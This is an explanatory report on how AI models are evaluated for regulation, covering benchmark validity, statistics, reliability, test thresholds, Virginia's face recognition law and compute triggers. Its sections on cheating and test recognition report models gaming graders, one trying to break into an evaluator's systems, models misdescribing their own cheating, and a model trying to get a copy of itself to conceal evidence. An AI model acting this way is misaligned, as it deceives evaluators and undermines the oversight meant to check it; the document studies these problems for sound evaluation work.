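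Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for evidence in the scores themselves. Benchmarks that measure the same quality should rank AI models in much the same order. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that gave unusable rankings, and compared the rest.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. For bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was frequently close to zero or negative, so the rankings were unrelated or even opposed. Ability benchmarks for "reasoning" and "knowledge", by contrast, ranked models so similarly that they may not measure two separate things.

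BBQ, a widely used bias test, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might one that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so what looks like a drop in prejudice may only be an improvement in reasoning. This strengthens the civil rights groups' complaint to NIST, because even evaluators who look for discrimination may be using a test that can't detect it.

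Benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal were more likely to produce similar rankings if they shared a scoring method than if they shared a subject, especially when an AI model did the judging. Two tests can therefore appear to confirm each other because they use the same kind of judge.

Desai and colleagues stress that low agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove they are badly made. "Safety" may cover several unrelated qualities, and some conflict. For example, models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Still, if a law required only a good score on "a safety benchmark", the choice of benchmark would determine which models look safe.

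### Narrow and broad claims from one science test

People can also overstate what a well-made benchmark shows. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates answer only 65% of them correctly. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), checks three claims that a high GPQA score might support.

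| Claim about the model | Verdict | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences | Mostly supported | Clear guidance on how to interpret a score |
| It can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Needs more evidence | More fields, such as medicine and engineering, and open-ended questions |
| It has general graduate-level reasoning ability | Largely unsupported | More kinds of reasoning, comparison with other reasoning tests, and tasks outside science |

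The researchers describe their ratings as subjective, and another panel might be stricter or more lenient. Their main point doesn't depend on the ratings. In a longer paper, *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), they argue that validity depends on the claim as well as the test, so a limited test can still support a limited claim. Rejecting GPQA because it doesn't measure reasoning would discard good evidence of how well models answer science questions.

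The 35 break-ins support the claim that the model can enter networks like these. They are weaker evidence that it could enter a working utility's network, and weaker still that it could cause a blackout, which would also require controlling physical equipment. Salaudeen and colleagues want developers to state which claims their tests support, and why, before an AI system is used in critical areas such as health care. This would take little effort and would expose gaps like these, but a developer can write a plausible defence of a poor test, so someone qualified has to review the statement.

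### How far off the score could be

Even for the narrowest claim, the score is only an estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two things it could estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. The regulator wants to know the generalized accuracy, since it isn't particularly interested in its own fifty replicas.

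The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. For a success rate *p* on *n* test items, each tried once, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.7 × 0.3/50) ≈ 0.065

and the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score:

0.70 ± 1.96 × 0.065 = 0.57 to 0.83

If a model enters 35 of 50 randomly drawn networks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 83%, and the score is compatible with a true rate at either end. If testers repeated the draw many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. Narrowing the margin from 13 percentage points to three would take about 900 replica networks.

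Running the test again is cheaper than building more replicas, but it helps only with some models. Recall model A, which enters the same 35 replicas every time, and model B, which has a 70% chance at each of the fifty on every attempt. Let *b* be the variance in success rates between networks, *w* the variance between repeated attempts on the same network, and *k* the number of runs. The standard errors are

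benchmark accuracy: √(*w*/(*kn*))

generalized accuracy: √((*b* + *w*/*k*)/*n*)

For model A, *b* is 0.21 and *w* is zero, and for model B the values are swapped. The 95% margins are as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| These fifty replicas, one run | None | ±13 points |
| These fifty replicas, five runs | None | ±6 points |
| All similar networks, one run | ±13 points | ±13 points |
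| All similar networks, five runs | ±13 points | ±6 points |

Five runs more than halve the uncertainty about model B. They don't reduce the uncertainty about how model A would fare on other networks, because all of it comes from which networks the engineers happened to build. The regulator can't tell from a single run which kind of model it has.

AI 800-3 also recommends a more elaborate method, the *generalized linear mixed model*. In a simple version, a model with ability *a* succeeds on a question of difficulty *d* with probability *p*, where

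ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

A model with an ability of 1 would answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 73% of the time and one of difficulty 2 only 27% of the time. The analyst estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, usually assuming that the difficulties follow a bell curve. This uses more of the data than a plain average does, so the intervals can be narrower. But it also requires more assumptions, and if those are wrong, the narrower interval may be wrong too. The method provides some ways to check the assumptions.

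Keller and colleagues tried this with 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (a subset of GPQA), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the different methods gave similar estimates of accuracy, but the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, notes that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark's questions without differing significantly on similar questions in general. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a higher score than its rival's without having shown that its model is better at science.

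The method also helps to find odd questions. Chemistry was the hardest subject for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a set of models averaged about 83%. Their results on each question were fairly consistent for reading simple tables, more like model A, and less consistent for judging whether an argument was logically valid, more like model B.

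Small samples make all this harder, but larger ones can be expensive. A single task in some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars, according to *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, developed at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, can work with fewer than 20 results per test because it borrows information from related tests. It also reports a range of plausible scores, which matters near a legal threshold. If a rule applies above 25%, it makes little sense to treat a model that scores 24.9% as harmless and one that scores 25.1% as dangerous. But the method assumes that the tests really are related, and the disagreement among safety benchmarks suggests that analysts should check this before pooling them.

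No statistical method can correct for a badly chosen set of test cases. The interval for the fifty replicas is valid only if they resemble a random draw from real grid networks, but engineers may have chosen the networks that were easiest to copy. If those are also the easiest to break into, the true rate could lie well outside the interval.

### What an average hides

Models A and B have the same average, but a company could rely on model A far more. Model B has a 0.7 chance of entering any given replica on each attempt, so its chance of succeeding on all five attempts is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. It would therefore enter only about eight of the fifty replicas every time, compared with 35 for model A. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* notes that failures on a fixed set of tasks can be studied and corrected, while a company can't plan around failures that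 change from one run to the next.

They divide reliability into four parts. *Consistency* is whether an AI agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. *Robustness* is whether it copes with a reworded request, a changed data format or a broken tool. *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. *Safety*, in their narrow sense, is how much damage its failures do. They wanted NIST to make each part a separate objective alongside accuracy.

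The researchers' measure of consistency for a task with a success rate *p* is

(2*p* − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. Model A scores 1, because its success rate on each replica is either 1 or 0. Model B scores 0.16. A model that failed at everything every time would also score 1, so the figure is useful only next to the accuracy.

Averages also don't show how severe failures are, because they count a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each. The comment recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average. When the researchers examined transcripts from a customer service benchmark, they found that the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores didn't show.

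A later version of the study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 models released up to mid-2026 and again finds little overall improvement in reliability. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA, a benchmark of general office-style tasks such as searching the web and handling files. The newest models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rate better. Consistency hardly changed, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as bigger ones. The agents mostly coped with technical faults, but many still had trouble when a request was reworded.

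This is decent evidence that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee reliability, though two benchmarks are a narrow base. One of them had only 26 usable tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Rabanser and colleagues also tried just one software set-up per benchmark and used an AI model to judge safety. Readers of an early published version found a mistake in how it stated the consistency calculation. If a regulator relied on an unpublished method, outside readers couldn't catch such mistakes.

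How reliable an agent needs to be depends on its use. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may suit a programmer who checks each suggestion. At the same success rate, an agent that issued 1,000 refunds a day with nobody checking would get about 100 wrong. A company that plans to leave an agent unattended should also look at its worst failures.

### Leaked questions and half-hearted testing

When a benchmark's answers leak into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. The risk is greater when benchmarks reuse existing material, and Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed took questions from human exams or other existing sources. An agent with internet access can also look up the answers during the test. In December 2025, NIST's AI center, then called CAISI, published an account of models cheating on tests. Its *Background* section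 reports that Scale AI caught models looking up answers, and that their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks.

The standard remedy is to keep the questions or answers private, as NIST does with its hidden test data. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, which even expert-made benchmarks contain. Writing new questions for every test avoids leaks for a while but takes experts' time. Testers can also reword the questions to see whether the score drops. A drop might mean the model had memorised the originals, but the Princeton results suggest that many models do worse on reworded requests anyway.

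Weak testing usually makes a model look less able than it is. *Capability elicitation* means drawing out what a model can do, for example by improving its instructions, giving it better tools or allowing more attempts. UK AISI reviewed 6,390 test transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found many reasons for misleadingly low scores. Some models had refused the task, and others had trouble with their tools. A refusal shows that the safeguards worked that time, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them.

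Small differences in set-up can change the results a lot. Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with those from an earlier large study. The two agreed well on ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, where answers had to match a set format, the average correlation was only 0.25, probably because the earlier study had shown the models worked examples first. Only three models appeared in both studies, so these figures are rough.

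The remedy is to put more effort into elicitation and record each change. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that testers who take this too far may tune a model to the quirks of one test. The regulator could guard against that by tuning on ten replicas and scoring on the other forty, which would widen its margin only from about 13 points to 14. A high score can therefore show that a model has an ability, but testers can't rule the ability out after a low score, however hard they tried, because a more skilled user might get more out of the model.

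### When models cheat

An agent can also get a high score in a way the testers didn't intend. NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, so that the result no longer measures the intended skill. The definition doesn't depend on what the model understood or whether it broke an explicit rule. NIST's AI center sorts cases into *solution contamination*, in which a model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, and *grader gaming*, in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

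The center reviewed its old test transcripts to see how often this had happened. There were too many to read by hand, so it gave them to several AI reviewers, along with examples of cheating and the intended solutions. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and the center counted a case if the average was at least 5 (CAISI, *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Successful cheating appeared in 0.3% of transcripts on one hacking benchmark, similarly small shares on a coding benchmark, and 4.8% on a second hacking benchmark. These figures are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed cases.

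In the 4.8%, the models crashed a server with a crude attack when they were supposed to exploit a specific software flaw. Whether that counts as cheating depends on the claim the score is supposed to support. It is cheating if the test measures how well models find and use such flaws. But the energy regulator might want to count it as a success, because a utility won't care how its server was crashed.

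CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes the center's remedies. The center now runs coding tests offline, and in hacking tests it lets models install software and visit only approved websites. This stops models from looking up solutions, but a strict limit can make a model look less capable than it would be in practice, because real programmers and hackers use the internet all the time. The center also rewrote its instructions, which had banned looking up any extra information about a flaw, even though the center thought it reasonable to download the affected program's source code. The new rule allows that download but bans ready-made attacks.

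Hidden checks can catch a program that works only on the examples its author could see. Shared rules for running tests would make results easier to compare. For example, the center had been running a popular coding benchmark with internet access while other testers ran it without, and it learned of the difference only by reading their published transcripts.

By 2026, cheating was affecting results much more seriously. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July, reported that every model the institute had checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, there were five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of cases. In one test, the testers had made the task impossible by mistake. The model being tested kept trying,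 and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

UK AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that training methods matter more. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic had found that more capable models generally cheated more. But they deliberately made their tests impossible to pass without cheating, which may explain some of the difference.

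Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. When UK AISI asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some insisted that the rules allowed it. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. The institute therefore has people review the transcripts behind every ability score it publishes. It believes that no undetected cheating has inflated those scores, but the reviews are slow, and they will get harder as models take on longer tasks and find less obvious shortcuts.

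In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and records how long each task takes a person. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* calls its "50% time horizon". GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's cheating.

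| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a drawback. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR had few long tasks to begin with, since only five of its 228 take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

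METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded from other OpenAI benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of others and couldn't fully automate AI research. That was a reasonable judgment, but a law with a limit at, say, 50 hours would have needed a rule for scoring cheats before anyone saw the results, because choosing the rule afterward would have meant choosing whether the model exceeded the limit.

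### Models that recognise a test

Closing every shortcut still wouldn't show that a model behaves the same way outside the test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model changed its behaviour. Recognition also matters less for a high score on a test of skill, because a model can't break into a network just by knowing that the network is a replica. But a model could do badly on purpose, which would make a low score even weaker evidence. The problem is greatest in tests of what a model *tends* to do, such as whether it obeys limits when nobody seems to be watching.

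A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much evidence can be lost. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in ordinary use. A well-behaved model always passes the test, and a badly behaved one passes only if it recognises the test and hides its behaviour. If *r* is the chance that it does so, the probability that a model that has passed is badly behaved is

0.1*r* / (0.1*r* + 0.9)

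Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, a safe model always passes, and a dangerous one passes with probability *r*. If *r* is zero, a pass rules out the danger. If *r* is 20%, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 2%. If *r* is 90%, a pass lowers it only to about 9%, so the regulator learns almost nothing. Nobody can measure *r* directly, because a dangerous model that successfully hides its behaviour looks like a safe one.

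Testers can reduce *r* by making the test more like ordinary work, with realistic files, messages and interruptions. That costs more, and more capable models may notice subtler clues. In a submission described in its *All Governance Papers*, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, urged NIST to develop methods for dealing with models that recognise tests.

Testers can also search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested. This works only if the reasoning is candid, and UK AISI's results show how often it leaves things out. METR praised OpenAI for not penalizing its models during training for what they write in their reasoning, since doing so could teach them to hide their intentions.

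Monitoring a model in real use avoids the artificial setting of a test. OpenAI monitored its own internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol and caught the model misbehaving, including trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR could become more worried if later models appear to misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't settle whether they have, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

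## Choosing the result that triggers a duty

The energy regulator now has a score of 35 break-ins out of 50, a margin of error and a list of doubts, but it still has to decide whether 35 is too many. If it decides only after seeing the score, the developer can argue that 35 is fine and critics that even ten would have been alarming, and nobody can prove either wrong. An if-then rule avoids this argument by fixing in advance which finding will trigger which duty. In the United States, for example, unemployed people can get extra weeks of benefits once their state's unemployment rate passes a set level.

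### The parts of an if-then rule

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments for AI in 2023, works through an example about weapons in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The table compares his example with a rule the energy regulator might write.

| Part | Energy regulator's rule | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The model breaks into replica grid networks | The model can coach someone through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction |
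| Threshold | At least 25 of 50 networks in eight hours | Perhaps a 10% chance of success for a non-expert with $50,000 and six months |
| Duty | Block requests for help with such attacks | Make sure that determined users can't get the advice and terrorists can't steal the model |
| Deadline | Before release | Before the company releases or even stores the model |
| Decider | The regulator | The company at first, with outside auditors and regulators later |

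A rule that lacks one of these parts is easy to get around. Without a deadline, for instance, a developer can promise safeguards and sell the model in the meantime.

Nobody can test Karnofsky's finding directly, because that would mean asking volunteers to build a weapon. Testers instead use easier tasks, such as chemistry questions, and argue that a model that fails those would also fail at the real task. A model that passes them might still be harmless. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests show a model is getting close to the dangerous ability. The buffer reduces the chance of missing a danger but increases the chance of a false alarm.

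People who disagree about the risk can still support the same rule. A legislator who expects AI models to be causing blackouts within a year would expect the rule to bring in safeguards soon. One who thinks they never will would expect it to require developers to do little more than some testing. Transformer called this approach evidence-based because no restriction takes effect until a finding triggers it.

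Both legislators have to trust the test, though, and Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely. Someone who thinks the danger is huge and close may find any if-then rule too lax. Karnofsky also thinks these rules are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. He would let early voluntary commitments include an escape clause that lets a company drop its promises if a less careful rival is about to overtake it. That is understandable, but it weakens the commitment when competition is fiercest.

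The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines warning signs that people might have written down in 2020, such as an AI model that appears to deceive its developers, and argues that models have since shown all of them or come close. Companies did not pause. This is partly hindsight, since the post's author chose the conditions after the events. But it is a good reason to write the threshold down early, because people can easily raise one they never wrote down.

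### Missed dangers and false alarms

Suppose developers build 100 models, five of which could help a criminal black out a region, and the regulator doesn't know which five. It is considering two cut-offs on its break-in test, with the invented rates below. The detection rate is the share of dangerous models the rule catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless models it restricts.

| | Cut-off of 20 break-ins | Cut-off of 35 break-ins |
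|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 2% |
| Dangerous models caught | 4 | 2 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless models restricted | 19 | About 2 |

At the lower cut-off, 19 of the 23 restricted models are harmless, even though the false-alarm rate is only 20%. Harmless models are so common that even 20% of them outnumber the dangerous ones. A developer whose model crosses this cut-off can truthfully say that it is probably harmless.

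Choosing 20 instead of 35 catches two more dangerous models and restricts 17 more harmless ones. If *M* is the cost of missing a dangerous model and *F* the cost of restricting a harmless one, the lower cut-off is better when

2*M* > 17*F*

or when *M* is more than 8.5 times *F*. Testing can supply the 2 and the 17, but it can't settle how *M* compares with *F*. Economists can estimate parts of both, such as lost sales and the price of a blackout. But someone still has to decide how to weigh deaths against delayed products. Two people can accept every number in the table and choose different cut-offs without either making a mistake. That is a good reason for elected officials to make the choice openly instead of leaving it to whoever designs the test.

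The two legislators may disagree again when they choose the cut-off, because the choice depends partly on how likely the danger is. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, *M* has to be about 45 times *F* to justify the lower cut-off. An if-then rule therefore lets them postpone only part of their argument about that likelihood.

In practice they would be arguing from worse information, because the 80% detection rate would be an educated guess. To measure it, testers would need a set of models they already know to be dangerous, much as NIST knows which of its photos show the same person, and no such set exists for blackouts.

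A standard could use both cut-offs, with a score of 20 triggering further testing and a score of 35 triggering restrictions. Then 23 models would undergo further testing, but only about four would face immediate restrictions. This also fits the break-even formula, under which a less burdensome duty requires less proof.

British police have faced the same choice with their face recognition system. Police chiefs learned from a review in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later because forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches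 that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%, according to council figures in Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access*.

Those figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct, which the chiefs would have needed to know to judge how much the higher threshold hurt investigations. Even with that information, they would have had to weigh unsolved crimes against innocent people coming under suspicion. Unsolved crimes affect the police directly, which may help explain the decision.

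### Virginia's 98% rule

The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) let police use face recognition only if NIST had evaluated the algorithm and it had achieved a true positive rate of at least 98% on one or more relevant sets of test photos. The algorithm also had to show "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) described Virginia as the first state to require a NIST evaluation for police use.

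The rule lapsed when the whole act expired on 1 July 2026, according to Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026). Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* now forbids campus police to buy or deploy the technology unless a statute expressly allows it. The 2022 act had replaced the same ban for local police, so that ban has presumably returned. The expiry therefore moved Virginia from a measured threshold to something close to strong precaution, without any new finding about the software.

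While it was in force, the 98% threshold excluded algorithms that had no independent test result. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) applied it more strictly than the act required. An algorithm needed 98% on at least five sets of photos when comparing two faces, or on three when searching a database. The department also told police to confirm that their vendor was supplying the version that had met the standard.

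But a true-positive rate covers only cases in which the right person is there to find. The directive set no limit on false matches. For database searches, it relied on NIST results with the match threshold at zero, a setting that NIST (2019) labels "investigation". According to slides by NIST's Patrick Grother, the software then returns the closest faces in the database for a person to review, however weak the resemblance.

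Suppose police run 1,000 searches this way, and the person they want is in the database in 600 of them. Software with a 98% true-positive rate puts the right face first in 588 searches and a wrong one in 12. In the other 400 searches, every face it returns is wrong. The top candidate is therefore an innocent person in 412 of the 1,000 searches, and the software still meets the 98% standard. (NIST's two-photo comparisons do fix a low rate of false matches, so algorithms that qualified by that route had met some limit.)

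The demographic requirement was weaker than it looked, because the act never said how small a "minimal" variation had to be. The services council's summary wrongly describes the act as requiring 98% across all demographic groups, which would have been a much clearer rule. A high overall rate doesn't guarantee small differences between groups. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* describes a British test in which one algorithm found the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person was in the database, yet its performance varied significantly by sex, skin colour and age.

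Police photos are also often worse than test photos. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that accuracy is much lower on surveillance images of people who aren't cooperating. NIST has added webcam pictures to its tests, but Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* argues that these still don't reproduce the blur, shadows and sunglasses of a real street. The Policing Project, which advises legislators on police technology, recommends testing the whole system as a police department uses it. That would include the officer who looks at the candidates, who is the only protection for those 412 people in the example above.

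An accuracy score cannot stop an officer from looking up an ex-girlfriend or treating a match as proof. Virginia addressed these misuses in other parts of the act, which listed 14 permitted uses, banned live tracking in public, made unauthorised searches a crime, and barred police from citing a match as probable cause for a warrant. Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* also required the State Police to write procedures for a second examiner to confirm initial findings. These rules probably protected an innocent suspect more than a slightly higher accuracy score would have.

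Nobody can check that guess against Virginia's experience. The act required police to publish data on their searches and a state agency to analyse the data by November 2025. But the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no department had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024. In a survey of 154 departments, three said they had used it. Two of them hadn't reported it because they wanted to protect investigations, and the third didn't know it had to. Most of the others had never considered using the technology, often for lack of money. The agency had nothing to analyse and made no recommendations, so the act expired without producing evidence on whether its threshold worked.

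### Compute, capability or harm

The trigger for Virginia's rule was a test of ability. The trigger in an AI law can also be training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model) or harm that has already happened.

| Trigger | Cost | When it works | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low, since developers can count it | Before or during training | Train more efficiently, or train a small model on a larger one's answers |
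| Tested capability | High, since it takes experts, time and good tests | After training, and ideally before release | Test half-heartedly, or choose an easy test |
| Observed harm | Low until someone has to prove the cause | After people have been hurt | Fail to look for harm, hide it, or blame the user |

Compute is the easiest trigger to apply and the only one that works before a model exists, but it is the least direct measure of danger. A compute threshold goes out of date even if nobody tries to evade it, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Capability tests come much closer to measuring what legislators care about, but they have all the elicitation and cheating problems described earlier. Actual harm is the most convincing evidence, and it may come soon enough for small, frequent incidents such as minor car crashes, but it comes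 too late for something as serious as a regional blackout.

The main laws on advanced models combine the three.

| | Compute | Capability | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | The European Commission can add a smaller model that it judges equally capable | Developers report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; the main duties also require over $500 million in annual revenue | Each large developer sets its own thresholds | Developers report critical safety incidents |
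| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as California | Each large developer sets its own thresholds | Developers report safety incidents |

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold and below the other two. No experiment showed that danger begins at either figure, but crossing the threshold mostly triggers process rules, and Casper and colleagues defended rough thresholds for such rules.

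The capability column is the weaker part of the American laws. In 2024, Transformer set out three options: companies could make voluntary commitments, governments could make companies write commitments and keep them, or governments could write the commitments themselves. It preferred the second option, arguing that nobody yet knew enough to put specific tests into law. California and New York have more or less adopted that approach. But a company that sets its own threshold can set it high or leave the duty vague. Google DeepMind's 2024 policy, for example, named dangerous capability levels without saying which safeguards each would require.

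It makes sense to use the triggers in order of cost, starting with the cheapest. A regulator can use compute to identify the few developers who have to run expensive tests, the test results to decide what safeguards they need, and incident reports to find dangers that the tests missed. Unless the regulator can also add models individually, as the European Commission can, this approach would still miss dangerous models that are small and specialised, which was one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047.

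### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of what it could do in tests. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they used it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

Hacking with a software flaw requires finding the flaw and then writing an *exploit*, a working attack that uses it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) explains that Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for the restriction. The model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and also found an improvement over earlier models. When testers directed the model and gave it network access, it carried out multi-stage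 attacks on vulnerable networks that would take human professionals days.

Anthropic based this decision on capability tests, but not on an if-then rule. Rathod (2026), a blogger who went through the model's 245-page documentation, describes the restriction as a judgment call that Anthropic's own safety policy did not require. No threshold fixed in advance obliged the company to act on its findings, and it made the decision itself. A rival with the same results could have released its model the next day. An existing benchmark might not have helped much either, since Mythos Preview solved every task on Cybench, a standard set of hacking problems. Once a model gets full marks, a test can't show how far past the threshold it is.

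Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence, found that the jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws was real and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Project Glasswing's partners reported finding many more, but spending on the search had also surged, so the increase could reflect a better model, a bigger effort, or both.

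Other evidence on finding flaws is mixed too. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that an earlier Anthropic model, released in February, had already found more than 500 flaws. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the lead developer of Curl, a widely used data-transfer program, said Mythos had found one minor bug in its code and raised several false alarms. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, saw a false-positive rate of about 30% when it used Mythos and two other models, though the rate fell once the models had more information about the systems they were searching.

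A rule triggered by "advanced hacking ability" would have left Anthropic and its critics arguing over which of these results counted. It would have been fairly clear whether the results met a trigger based on writing exploits. That trigger is also more useful to the energy regulator, because many utilities are slow to repair publicly known flaws, and a criminal who can turn one of those into a working attack doesn't need to discover a new one.

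The restriction looks reasonable on this evidence, partly because it was limited and easy to reverse. By June Anthropic had released a related model, Claude Fable 5, for general use with added safeguards. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, other developers' models would have reached the same level within about seven months, so Anthropic could give defenders that much time at most. Delaying the next developer's release would require a rule that applies to all developers.

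## Turning a test into a standard and a standard into law

Anthropic could rely on its own tests when it held back Mythos Preview, because the decision bound nobody else. A rule that binds every developer needs a test they all run the same way. The energy regulator devised its fifty replica networks, eight-hour limit and cut-off of 25 break-ins itself, so a developer could fairly object that another agency would have built different networks and got a different score.

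A standard would answer that objection if enough people had agreed to it. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) distinguishes standards from the voluntary guidelines that agencies write themselves. It uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". By that definition, NIST's AI 800-2 will remain a guideline even when it is final, because NIST decides what goes into it.

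### How a committee writes a standard

ISO's members are national standards organisations, one per country. ISO shares its main AI committee, SC 42, with a sister body for electrical technology. If the energy regulator wanted an international standard for its break-in test, a member country would submit a proposal, and the committee would vote on whether to start work. Countries that wanted to take part would name experts to write a draft and revise it in response to comments. The draft would then go to all national members for a vote, usually followed by more revision and a final vote before publication.

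A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries vote and nobody else does, at most seven can vote against, so the draft needs 23 votes in favour, not just the 20 that equal two-thirds. Consensus doesn't mean unanimity, but the committee has to try to settle serious objections instead of just outvoting them.

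Other standards bodies require less agreement. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) note in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical rules for the internet, requires only "rough consensus". Since the 1980s, small groups of companies have also formed consortia, which work faster because they consult fewer people.

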